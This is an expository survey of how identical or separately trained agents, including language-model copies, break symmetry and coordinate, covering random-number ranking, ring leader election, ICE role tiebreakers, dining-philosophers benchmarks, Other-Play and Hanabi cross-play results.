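Messages can still help copies that need to choose the same action. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four repeated games, with or without exchanging a sentence before each round. In one game, Snowdrift, both players get 3 if both take A and nothing if both take B. If they differ, the one who took B gets 5 and the other gets 1. Without messages, 86% of the pairs running Qwen 2.5 7B alternated every round between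 both taking A and both taking B. Across all models and games, messages reduced how often an agent switched actions, from 64% of rounds to 19%, mostly because pairs settled on A.

Players can do well in all of these games without dividing roles. In Snowdrift, for example, the total is 6 whether both take A or only one does. The experiment therefore can't show whether small models could agree on different roles by talking.

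### Drawing and ranking numbers

Copies can separate by talking if they put random numbers in their messages:

1. Each agent draws *k* random bits and reads them as a number.
2. All the agents broadcast their numbers.
3. Each agent sorts the numbers from highest to lowest and finds its own place in the list.
4. Agents with equal numbers draw again.
5. A shared rule gives each place a role, such as "the highest number proceeds".

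If two robots at a corridor draw 612 and 87, the robot with 612 proceeds and the other yields.

When copies randomize without communicating, each acts directly on its random draw, so an unlucky draw can cause a collision. Robots that exchange random numbers first discover a tie while they are still at opposite ends of the corridor, and resolving it takes one more message. Apart from that delay, they do as well in the crossing game as robots with ID numbers.

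The chance that *n* agents all draw different numbers has the same formula as the chance that they pick different targets at random, with 2ᵏ possible numbers in place of the targets:

chance of no tie = (1 − 1/2ᵏ) × (1 − 2/2ᵏ) × … × (1 − (*n* − 1)/2ᵏ)

A task has only so many targets, but agents can make the range of numbers as large as they like.

| Bits per agent | 2 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
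| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 99.996% |

When ties are rare, each extra bit roughly halves the chance of one. If the group only needs a leader, only a tie for the highest number matters. With ten agents and 10 bits, the highest number is unique 99.5% of the time. Language models should get their numbers from an ordinary random number generator, since they often write the same "random" strings.

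The agents must all compare the same numbers. Hayler and colleagues quote a strategy that Claude Opus 4.5 proposed for a game in which two players try to pull the same lever out of five. If both players copy each other's last choice, they just swap levers, so exactly one should move. Under Claude's rule, each player starts with lever 1, then switches to the other player's lever if it has a higher number than their own, and otherwise stays. But each player sees the levers numbered in a different order, so they can disagree about which lever has the higher number.

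This rule fails whenever the first choices differ. Each player has pulled its own lever 1, so each sees the other at a higher number, and both move. Each now sees the other at lever 1, which is lower, so both stay permanently. Claude had assumed that if one player sees a higher number, the other sees a lower one. That would be true if each player had broadcast a number, but here each compares numbers from its own private list.

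Agents with a conflict of interest also have a reason to lie. In the crossing game, a robot that always announces the highest possible number gets the better role, and two robots that both do this tie forever. A different rule removes this incentive. Each robot sends a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one whose number is 1 to 50 places ahead of the other's, with 0 following 100. This is rock-paper-scissors with 101 moves. If one robot picks its number uniformly at random, and neither sees the other's number before choosing, the other robot has the same chance of winning whatever it sends.

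### Electing a leader on a ring

On a ring, a processor can't broadcast to everyone at once, because it can send messages only to its neighbour. Itai and Rodeh showed how identical processors can still elect a leader if each has its own random number generator. In their simplest method, the processors move in lockstep and know the size of the ring, *n*. At first they are all active, and each phase lasts *n* steps:

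1. If *a* processors are active, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a* and sends a one-bit message, which Itai and Rodeh call a pebble, round the ring.
2. Every processor counts the pebbles that pass, so by the end of the phase all of them know how many candidates there were.
3. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there were several, only they stay active. If there were none, the same processors try again.

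Two processors need 2 phases on average, the same as copies that retry the XOR game. The average approaches 2.44 phases for large rings and stays below *e* (about 2.72) for every size. A group that chose new volunteers each time without eliminating anyone would need about 2.72 tries. Each phase sends an average of one pebble round the ring, so a ring of a hundred processors transmits about 244 bits.

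A second method also uses the times at which the pebbles pass. Each processor writes down a 1 for each step in which it sees a pebble and a 0 for each step in which it doesn't. The records are all rotations of one another, so each processor can work out the others from its own. If no two records are equal, the processor whose record comes first in alphabetical order becomes the leader. The method fails if there are no pebbles or if they form a repeating pattern, such as two pebbles on opposite sides of a ring of four. For large rings, it needs about 1.58 phases on average when each processor sends a pebble with probability 1/*n*. Sending more pebbles saves time but uses more bits.

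Processors in a ring can eliminate one another with coin tosses even if they don't share a clock. In each round, every active processor tosses a coin and passes the result to the next active one. A processor drops out if it tossed 0 and received 1. At least one always survives, because a processor can drop out only if another tossed 1. About a quarter of the active processors drop out per round while several remain. After enough rounds, each survivor sends a counter around the ring to check that it is the only one left, and if it isn't, the election starts again.

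All these methods require the processors to know *n*. If they don't, no program can compute the ring's size, stop, and guarantee even a small chance of being right for every size. Suppose a program sometimes stops on a ring of five and correctly reports "five". On a long enough ring, some stretch of processors will almost certainly draw random numbers that reproduce the messages of that run. A processor at the end of the stretch has received the same messages as in that run, so it also stops and reports "five".

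The same obstacle affects leader election, because a leader can measure the ring by sending a message round it. *Non-Uniform Content-Oblivious Leader* (2025) concludes that no program for rings of unknown size can both elect a leader among anonymous processors and guarantee that they know when the election is over. Itai and Rodeh offer a weaker solution for measuring the ring, in which all messages eventually stop and the answer is very probably right, but no processor can be sure that the work is finished.

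The processors can always elect exactly one leader even if they know only that the ring's size *n* is at least *N* but less than 2*N*. For example, if there are between 8 and 15 processors, a message that travels 15 steps reaches all of them and returns to its sender exactly once. The range can't include both a size and its double, because a program that always measures a ring of *N* processors correctly must sometimes be wrong on a ring of 2*N*.

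### How internet calls settle a role conflict

Internet calling software uses random numbers to break this kind of tie. *RFC 8445* (Keranen, 2018) specifies ICE, a procedure that two devices use to find a working network path between them. One device has the controlling role and makes the final choice of path, while the other has the controlled role. In some setups, such as when a third party arranges the call, both devices can claim the same role.

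Each device therefore has a 64-bit random number, the tiebreaker, which it includes in the requests it sends to test a path. A device that receives a request from another device in its own role compares the two numbers:

| Both devices claim to be | Receiver's number is larger or equal | Receiver's number is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | It keeps its role and returns an error | It switches to controlled |
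| Controlled | It switches to controlling | It keeps its role and returns an error |

A device that gets the error, number 487, switches roles. Whichever request arrives first, the device with the larger number ends up in control.

Two devices draw the same number about once in 18 billion billion pairs. If that happens while both claim control and their requests cross, each keeps its role and sends the other an error. The errors then make both switch to controlled, so they still have the same role. But a device that switches after an error must also change its number, so they will almost certainly take different roles after the next comparison. Exchanging the numbers doesn't require a separate round, because they travel in requests that the devices send anyway.

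### Ranking agents inside a neural network

Patil and colleagues prove that no method using the same number of random bits does better than drawing and ranking numbers when copies play a different-choice game. In their setting, *n* players choose among *n* actions, and each player sends the others *k* random bits. The best possible chance that all choose differently equals the chance of no tie, given above. If there is no tie, the players can rank themselves by their bits, and the first player takes the first action, the second player the second, and so on. If two players send the same bits, they have had the same inputs throughout, so they choose the same action.

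The proof assumes that the players use no random bits beyond those they share. But two copies that tie could each toss a private coin before acting, which would separate them half the time. Without messages, the formula gives a zero chance of success, although private coin tosses succeed half the time in the XOR game.

The messages in this model don't reveal who sent them. An agent can still find its place in the list from its own number, but it also has to know how many agents sent each number. Otherwise, two agents that both sent 612 would each see a single 612 and assume it was their own.

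Patil and colleagues trace the use of random bits for coordination to a 2005 journal article that Case, Jain and colleagues first presented at a conference as *On Learning to Coordinate* (2003). Case and colleagues prove that algorithms with a bounded number of random bits can learn to coordinate in more cases than deterministic algorithms can. Patil and colleagues apply this to the XOR game and turn it into a design for neural networks.

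Their design, Diamond Attention, builds the ranking into attention, the part of a network that sets the weight of each piece of information. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shares it with the team. It then ignores every teammate with a lower number but still sees all the tasks. The agent with the highest number sees no teammates and chooses from the tasks alone, and the agent with the lowest number takes everyone into account. The agents run the same network and act at once, but no two ignore the same set of teammates.

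The table below gives success rates in different-choice games with as many actions as players. The first number in each cell is for agents that always take their network's most probable action, and the second is for agents that sample from the network's probabilities.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | Trained with 2, tested with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking mask | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
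| Same network without the mask | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.22 | 0.0 / 0.22 |
| Dropout instead of the mask | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.22 | 0.0 / 0.22 |
| Six standard baselines | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.22 | 0.0 / 0.22 |
| MAT, in which agents choose in turn | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.44 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network. This adds randomness but, unlike the mask, doesn't provide a ranking that all the agents know. In these games, dropout performed no better than having no mask.

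The design fails most clearly in the last column, where networks trained with two players and three actions never succeeded with three players. Random choice would have succeeded 22% of the time. With two players, a network can learn one action for the higher number and another for the lower, and never has to learn when to use the third. A hand-written rule that "the agent in place *k* takes action *k*" would not have this problem. Training also failed with five players, who succeed by chance only 3.8% of the time and so rarely get a reward to learn from.

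The mask helped networks transfer to larger armies in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft. Networks with the mask won 83% of the battles they had trained on and 50% of battles between larger armies. Networks with dropout or no mask won every training battle but none of the larger ones. This is weaker evidence about symmetry than the XOR game, because the soldiers already differ in position and health. In a food-gathering task, where the agents' positions also differed, the network did about as well without the mask as with it.

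### Language models electing a leader

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller et al., 2025) tested whether copies of a language model can organize themselves by sending messages. It placed 4, 8 or 16 of these agents in a network where each could message only its neighbours. In one task, exactly one agent had to become leader, and the agents had enough rounds for information to cross the whole network. In another, all the agents had to agree on 0 or 1. In a third, each agent had to join a group that none of its neighbours joined.

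| Model | Agree on a value | Elect one leader | Differ from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 14% |

Every agent had a name, such as Emma or Dorothy, and knew its neighbours' names, so the agents could elect a leader without random numbers by choosing the first name in alphabetical order. The best models elected a leader almost as reliably as they agreed on a value, so the need for different roles does not explain why the third task was hard. That task required every pair of neighbours to differ after only four to six rounds of messages, whereas an election only requires everyone to accept one name.

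### Five copies sharing forks

In the dining philosophers problem, a classic of computer science, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. They fail if they all do the same thing, though they don't each need a different action.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the five seats to copies of one model. Each episode had up to 30 steps, and at each step every agent could grab its left or right fork, put down what it held, or wait. If two agents reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent got it. An episode counted as a deadlock as soon as all the forks were taken and nobody held two, or if the agents ran out of time.

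The table gives the results without messages. The agents acted at the same time in the first pair of columns, and one at a time in a fixed order in the second pair.

| Model | Episodes of each kind | Deadlock, all at once | Meals per 30 steps | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 9.1 | 0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 13.4 | 0% | 3.5 |
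| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 13.7 | 60.0% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 13.1 | 25.0% | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 8.1 | 0% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 4.4 | 0% | 1.7 |

When the agents acted simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than random choice did, although the difference for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance. Copies that reason alike often all reach in the same direction, which rarely happens when agents choose at random. Three models still produced more meals than random choice, because their agents ate more before a deadlock or in episodes without one.

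Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often, with all the agents still acting at once:

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% | 4.4 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 4.2 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 16.7 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 16.0 |
| Instruction to wait at times | 20 | 0% | 8.3 |
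| Instruction to grab in an order set by number | 20 | 0% | 22.0 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5% | 17.6 |
| No stated goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 4.4 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 8.2 |
| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 20 | 80% | 5.0 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 33.3 |

A result of 0% over 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%, but the large drops are too big to be due to chance.

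One round of messages didn't help Gemini, and Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, though the rise could be chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that agents need several rounds to settle on different plans. This is plausible because agents that all announce "I'll take my left fork" may also all respond in the same way. In later rounds, small differences in what they write can grow into different plans.

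The timing of the messages may also explain the result. The paper describes a single round of messages as happening before the agents act, but under its printed action prompt, agents give a message and an action in the same reply. A separate discussion prompt appears only in the conditions with several rounds. If agents in the single-round condition used only the action prompt, a message could affect only the next step, which is too late if all five grab the same side at the start. A deadlock on the first step would also explain why memory made no clear difference, because the agents would have had nothing to remember.

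With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76% of the time, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model. They had no instructions to draw and rank random numbers, which might have produced the same separation in one round.

### Waiting, numbered seats and larger tables

Telling agents to sometimes wait is a form of randomization without messages. It prevented deadlock but produced only half as many meals as three rounds of messages did, because waiting agents do not pick up forks.

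Setting the order of forks by agent number worked best. Agents with even numbers had to take their right fork first, and agents with odd numbers their left. Agents 0 and 1 therefore both reach first for the fork between them, and the one that doesn't get it must wait without a fork, so the five agents can't end up holding one fork each. The number of meals was the same in all 20 episodes, which suggests that the agents followed the rule exactly. This order also produced the least equal distribution of meals of any condition. The lower-numbered agent gets every contested fork, so the same agents can repeatedly go hungry.

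The instruction to predict the neighbours did surprisingly well, given that copies can't use predictions of each other to act differently. It also told the agents to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab at the same time. Agents that sample their answers will follow such advice only some of the time, which is enough to separate them.

Doubling the table to ten agents cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 76.7% to 16.7%, and that of random choice from 13.3% to 0%, with 30 episodes each. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with more agents. This can't fully explain Gemini's drop. If five agents choosing independently all grab the same side on the first step 90% of the time, ten such agents would do so about 81% of the time. Gemini's agents probably behaved differently when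 the prompt stated that there were ten agents. Exact copies that all reached left would deadlock at a table of any size.

### Taking turns

MAT solved the XOR game by having its agents act in turn, but this takes one step per agent and requires an order set beforehand. Copies that set this order by ranking random numbers can instead use the ranks to assign roles directly, and then all act at once.

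Taking turns also helps only if the agents use what they see. Five philosophers who each take their left fork whenever it is free will deadlock even if they act one at a time, because each left fork is a different fork. The last philosopher can see that their right fork is gone, and must leave their left fork on the table to avoid the deadlock.

In DPBench, Claude Opus 4.5's agents deadlocked for a different reason in 60% of the episodes where agents took turns. They spent 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents, and ran out of time. They still ate slightly more than Gemini's agents, which never deadlocked.

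*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models in 30 episodes each. Five copies of a model took turns for five rounds, in an order that changed every round. Eating was now a separate action, so a meal took at least three turns.

| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
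| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

Mistral's agents usually avoided deadlock but never ate. They scored 0.83 on the researchers' combined measure, well above GPT-5.4's 0.45, because the measure gave a large bonus to any episode without a deadlock, even if no agent ate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then trained Qwen3-14B to maximize this measure. In the one training run they evaluated, the trained agents deadlocked in 90% of episodes and ate less than half as much as before training.

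## Agents trained apart and the Other-Play method

Two copies of an agent share every arbitrary choice that went into it, but agents from separate training runs may not, even if both runs used the same algorithm on the same task. When their choices differ, agent 1 runs a function *f*₁ and agent 2 runs a different function *f*₂, so they can give different outputs for the same input.

Suppose a company trains a network to control both players in the XOR game, labeled player 1 and player 2. It learns to have one player always take A and the other always take B. By chance, about half of training runs give A to player 1, and the rest give it to player 2. Each network succeeds every time when it plays with itself. But if player 1 comes from one run and player 2 from another, they succeed only if both runs made the same choice. Otherwise the two networks assign opposite roles to the labels, so both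 players take the same action in every round.

Researchers call the first test self-play and the second cross-play. The cross-play score of runs X and Y averages the two ways of mixing them:

cross-play = ½ × [*J*(X₁, Y₂) + *J*(Y₁, X₂)]

Here *J* is the expected total reward, and X₁ is the part of run X's policy that controls player 1. In the XOR game, these networks score 1 in self-play and 1/2 in cross-play, averaged over many pairs of runs.

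Agents trained separately also have trouble making matching choices, which is easy for copies of the same agent. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately trained agents to work together the first time they meet.

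### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which learning method designers should choose when they build agents separately. The designers can agree on a method but not on the policies it produces, and they share no names for the actions or situations in the game.

Their answer uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, if a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, swapping "up" and "down" everywhere gives the same task. Self-play looks for the policy that does best with itself:

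maximize *J*(π¹, π²)

Other-Play looks for the policy that does best, on average, when a random symmetry φ relabels the partner's part:

maximize the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

A policy that relies on an arbitrary choice scores badly on this test because the relabelled partner has often made a different choice. Crawford and Haller's attainable strategies are restricted in much the same way, since they treat actions alike until something distinguishes them.

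Other-Play needs only a small change to ordinary training. In each episode, every agent sees and acts on the game through its own random relabelling. The designer can use any self-play algorithm but has to supply the list of symmetries.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine. Under Other-Play, suppose each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *p* and otherwise pulls one of the nine. Relabelling scrambles the nine, so the expected reward is:

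0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9

This is 0.11 when *p* is 0 and 0.9 when *p* is 1, and no value in between does better than 0.9. Other-Play therefore chooses the lever that self-play would never choose:

| Training method | Reward with its training partner | Average reward with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is useful because it is unique, like the red option in Tewolde and colleagues' colour game. If all ten levers had a reward of 1, Other-Play could do no better than choosing at random, which has an expected reward of 0.1.

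The designers also have to agree to use the method. An Other-Play agent that meets a self-play agent gets nothing in this game, because the Other-Play agent pulls the 0.9 lever and the self-play agent pulls one of the other nine.

### The Hanabi results of 2020

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other limited hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Swapping any of the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used these swaps as the symmetries.

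The Hanabi experiments used four variants of SAD, which was then the best reinforcement-learning method for the game, with 12 agents trained on each variant. The agents differed in their random seeds and network layouts. Two variants also trained agents to predict whether each card was playable.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
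| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The problem barely showed in self-play scores. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed such conventions and barely lowered self-play scores. The prediction task alone helped even more, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

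Other-Play could not remove every private convention. For example, an agent can use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours does not change this convention. One agent trained with Other-Play used this convention, and it was the worst partner in its group.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. This is better evidence for the Other-Play agent's full training method than for relabelling alone, because its training also included the prediction task. Hayler and colleagues report that later methods score more than 24 points in cross-play.

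### What Other-Play recommends in the XOR game

The lever game has one lever that both agents can identify, but the XOR game has no equivalent because its good outcomes come only in mirror-image pairs.

Hu and colleagues' original definition relabels actions but not players. Treutlein and colleagues extend it so that, when the players are interchangeable, each agent may receive either player's part of the policy. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the policy assigns to action A for players 1 and 2. Without relabelling, the players always succeed if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

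If only the players may be relabelled, each agent independently receives player 1's part or player 2's part with equal probability. Each then takes A with the average probability *m* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2. As with any shared random strategy, the chance of success is therefore 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is at most 1/2.

If only the actions may be relabelled, each agent's A and B are swapped half the time, independently of the other agent's. Each agent then takes A half the time whatever the policy, so every policy succeeds half the time. Allowing both kinds of relabelling gives the same result.

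| What may be relabelled | Best chance of success | Policies that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | One player takes A and the other takes B |
| Players | 1/2 | Any in which *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1 |
| Actions | 1/2 | Every policy |
| Players and actions | 1/2 | Every policy |

In the last two rows, Other-Play ranks a fair coin no higher than "everyone takes A". It correctly treats a division of roles as arbitrary, but it provides no other way to get the agents into different roles.

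The crossing game has the same problem, although its actions have different payoffs and so cannot be swapped by relabelling. Suppose both robots want to maximize their total payoff. Under player relabelling, a policy with fixed roles earns each robot −0.25 on average, because both may be assigned to proceed. Under Other-Play, each robot proceeds with an average probability of 3/14. This is the best mix if both robots use the same one, and it earns each 0.32, compared with 1.5 if they had agreed on who proceeds.

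Other-Play avoids depending on a convention that the partner may not have. If the designers can agree on player labels and their meanings, they should tell the algorithm not to treat the players as interchangeable.

### When several policies tie

Other-Play can also produce incompatible policies. In the matching game with shared action names, relabelling the players leaves two perfect policies, "everyone takes A" and "everyone takes B", and separate training runs may produce different ones.

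Treutlein and colleagues found that this can happen even when the agents share no names for their actions. In their example, two agents each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 in a round if they match and −1 if they don't, and each sees what the other pulled in the first round. Other-Play has them choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching, and if they don't, they choose at random again. Both plans earn 0.5 on average, but if one agent plans to repeat after a match and the other plans to switch, the pair averages −0.5.

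Bhaskar described this same clash between keeping and swapping for players of the XOR game. In the experiments, separate Other-Play runs learned both plans. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may also explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

Designers who train agents separately can use a shared tie-breaking function to choose among Other-Play policies. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, records how they play, and replaces the names in each record with numbers in order of first appearance. A fixed random network then assigns each record a value, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average value. If all designers use the same network and train enough policies, they should choose compatible ones. With 32 policies to choose from, agents came close to the best possible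 cross-play score in two small games.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free coordination problem, in which designers share a learning algorithm but each receives the game with its labels scrambled. They argue that this result counts against the problem as a model of zero-shot coordination, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary random network to break ties have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out.

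In their second game, two agents try to choose the same one of two levers in each of two rounds, and in a third round only agent 1 has an extra task. The extra task makes the agents distinguishable, so Other-Play can give them different roles. If they miss in the first round, one switches and the other stays, so they always match in the second. They then earn 2 in total, compared with 1.5 if both choose again at random.

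But the extra task does not determine which agent should switch. If two runs learn opposite answers, agents paired across those runs will clash, since both may stay or both may switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer agents to randomize here, but the objective rewards assigning roles.

Agents might differ further when designers write their own versions of the same algorithm. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this by training Other-Play agents with 22 variants of the code. They discarded 11 variants whose agents played poorly even with their own training partners. Among the remaining 11, agents from different variants scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same variant. The result covers one game and one underlying training algorithm, but it suggests that the usual test, which changes only the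 random seed, doesn't miss a much larger failure.

### Staying random for longer

Agents can also avoid arbitrary conventions without a list of symmetries. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use ordinary training with an unusually large bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. The bonus discourages the agent from committing to one of several equally good actions. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. They found that this can greatly improve cross-play between agents trained with different random seeds, but that in some games the method can't find the best policy that treats symmetric options alike.

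Suppose training with player labels in the XOR game maximizes the chance of success plus an entropy bonus, which is α times the entropy of each player's choice, measured with natural logarithms. If α is below 1/2, the best policies favour one assignment of roles, and separate runs can favour opposite ones. If α is above 1/2, the only best policy is for each player to flip a fair coin. Separate runs then learn the same policy, but it succeeds only half the time. Switching to the most probable action after training would not help, because both actions are equally probable, and if both networks broke the tie by choosing A, they would never succeed.

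### Following a partner's attention

In some tasks, separately trained agents can't single out a good option in advance. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which two agents must privately pick the same card out of five after seven steps of deliberation. During training, the colours and positions are scrambled differently for each agent, so neither can learn to rely on "red" or "the leftmost card".

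Other-Play correctly avoids both conventions, but its agents then match only about a fifth of the time, even with their training partners. High-entropy training also did not raise cross-play above chance.

Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, adds a signal that the agents create during the game. Each agent's network gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others, and its partner receives a map of those weights, translated into the partner's view. Extra training encourages each agent to focus on the objects that its partner will focus on next. With MATE, agents picked the same card 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play.

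All three parts of the method were necessary. Without Other-Play, agents did perfectly with their training partners but no better than chance with other agents. Without the partner's map, or without the training that ties attention to objects, they never did better than chance.

An attention map works like a message, so identical agents that first look at different cards would still need randomness to settle which one follows the other and which one keeps to its own card. In the card game, they have seven steps to settle this, and they finish with the same choice. Benintendi and colleagues leave for future work the question of using attention to divide labour.

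### Language models in nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested zero-shot coordination with language models in nine games, including the narrow tunnel. Five are about signals, two about matching choices, and two about passing through a narrow place. Some models chose each action when prompted. Others wrote a program in advance that could play either side. The prompts explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high score in it.

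Programs make it easy to compare self-play with cross-play. The table gives average scores in the tunnel, where agents lose a point for each turn that they take:

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.0 | −5.0 | −17.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.2 | −5.2 | −17.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.3 | −5.7 | −13.3 |
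| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.0 | −68.3 | −34.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.8 | −36.8 | −26.9 |

Most of the programs got through quickly when they controlled both agents. One of Claude's programs made the agent heading right wait, while one of GPT-5.2's gave that agent priority. Either rule works when both agents follow it. If the two programs are paired, both agents wait or both try to enter, depending on which program starts at which end.

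Two of three pairs of programs that Claude wrote separately also got stuck. The sample is small, but it shows that two outputs of one model needn't be copies in the relevant sense. The runs share the same weights, but each makes its own arbitrary choice when writing the program that drives the robot.

In a second game, two agents cross a fragile bridge, which collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. One of Grok's programs made player 0 the leader. Grok's programs averaged −9 when paired with themselves and −173 with other models' programs, because a collapse subtracts 1,000 points. One of GPT-5.2's programs had the agents choose at random whenever both stepped onto the bridge together. GPT-5.2's programs were slower with themselves, averaging −13, but averaged −24 with other models' programs. A random rule takes longer than fixed roles but doesn't require the partner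 to use the same role assignment.

Language models have one advantage over networks that see only unlabelled options, because they share the names in the game's description. In one signalling game, programs written by different models agreed to link the first card with action A and the second with action C. They averaged 9.5 out of 10, more than the 8 from the safe choice. But the description can also suggest more than one convention. When one lever paid slightly more than the others and a red arrow marked a different one, Gemini's programs reliably chose the higher payoff and Claude's chose the arrow every time.

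### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

In the signalling game Cat & Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal, signal with a light without losing points, or end the game and receive 1 point. Removing the wall is the safe choice because it guarantees a net 5 points, while the light earns 10 only if both players agree on what it means.

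GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. This fell to about 5% when the experimenters told it that its partner was an identical instance of itself. It usually turned on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

The information should have made a convention safer, since copies share whatever rule *f* contains. But Alice with a cat, Alice with a dog and Bob all receive different prompts, and *f* has to produce the same convention from all three. The model had no natural code that its copy would recognize, but it behaved as if it did. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also became less cautious. When they saw a dog, they removed the wall in around half of cases, down from over 95%.

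More reasoning had mixed effects in the standard game. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 6% of the time at low effort and 11% at high effort. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 as effort increased, because its reasoning more often relied on a shared convention that did not exist.

### A prompt rule against arbitrary roles

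Hayler and colleagues propose that developers share a coordination-friendly definition, which is a short set of coordination principles. Their handwritten version tells a model to reject any policy that relies on an arbitrary signal and to check whether there is "a role assignment that could be flipped". This applies the idea behind Other-Play through a prompt instead of training.

The table shows how the rule affected models that chose each action in response to a prompt and played with another instance of themselves. The repeated game is a ten-round version of Cat & Dog with levers instead of animals.

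| Game | Model | Score without rule | Score with rule | Failures without rule | Failures with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.8 | 5.0 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat & Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9% | 0% |
| Repeated game | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Repeated game | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
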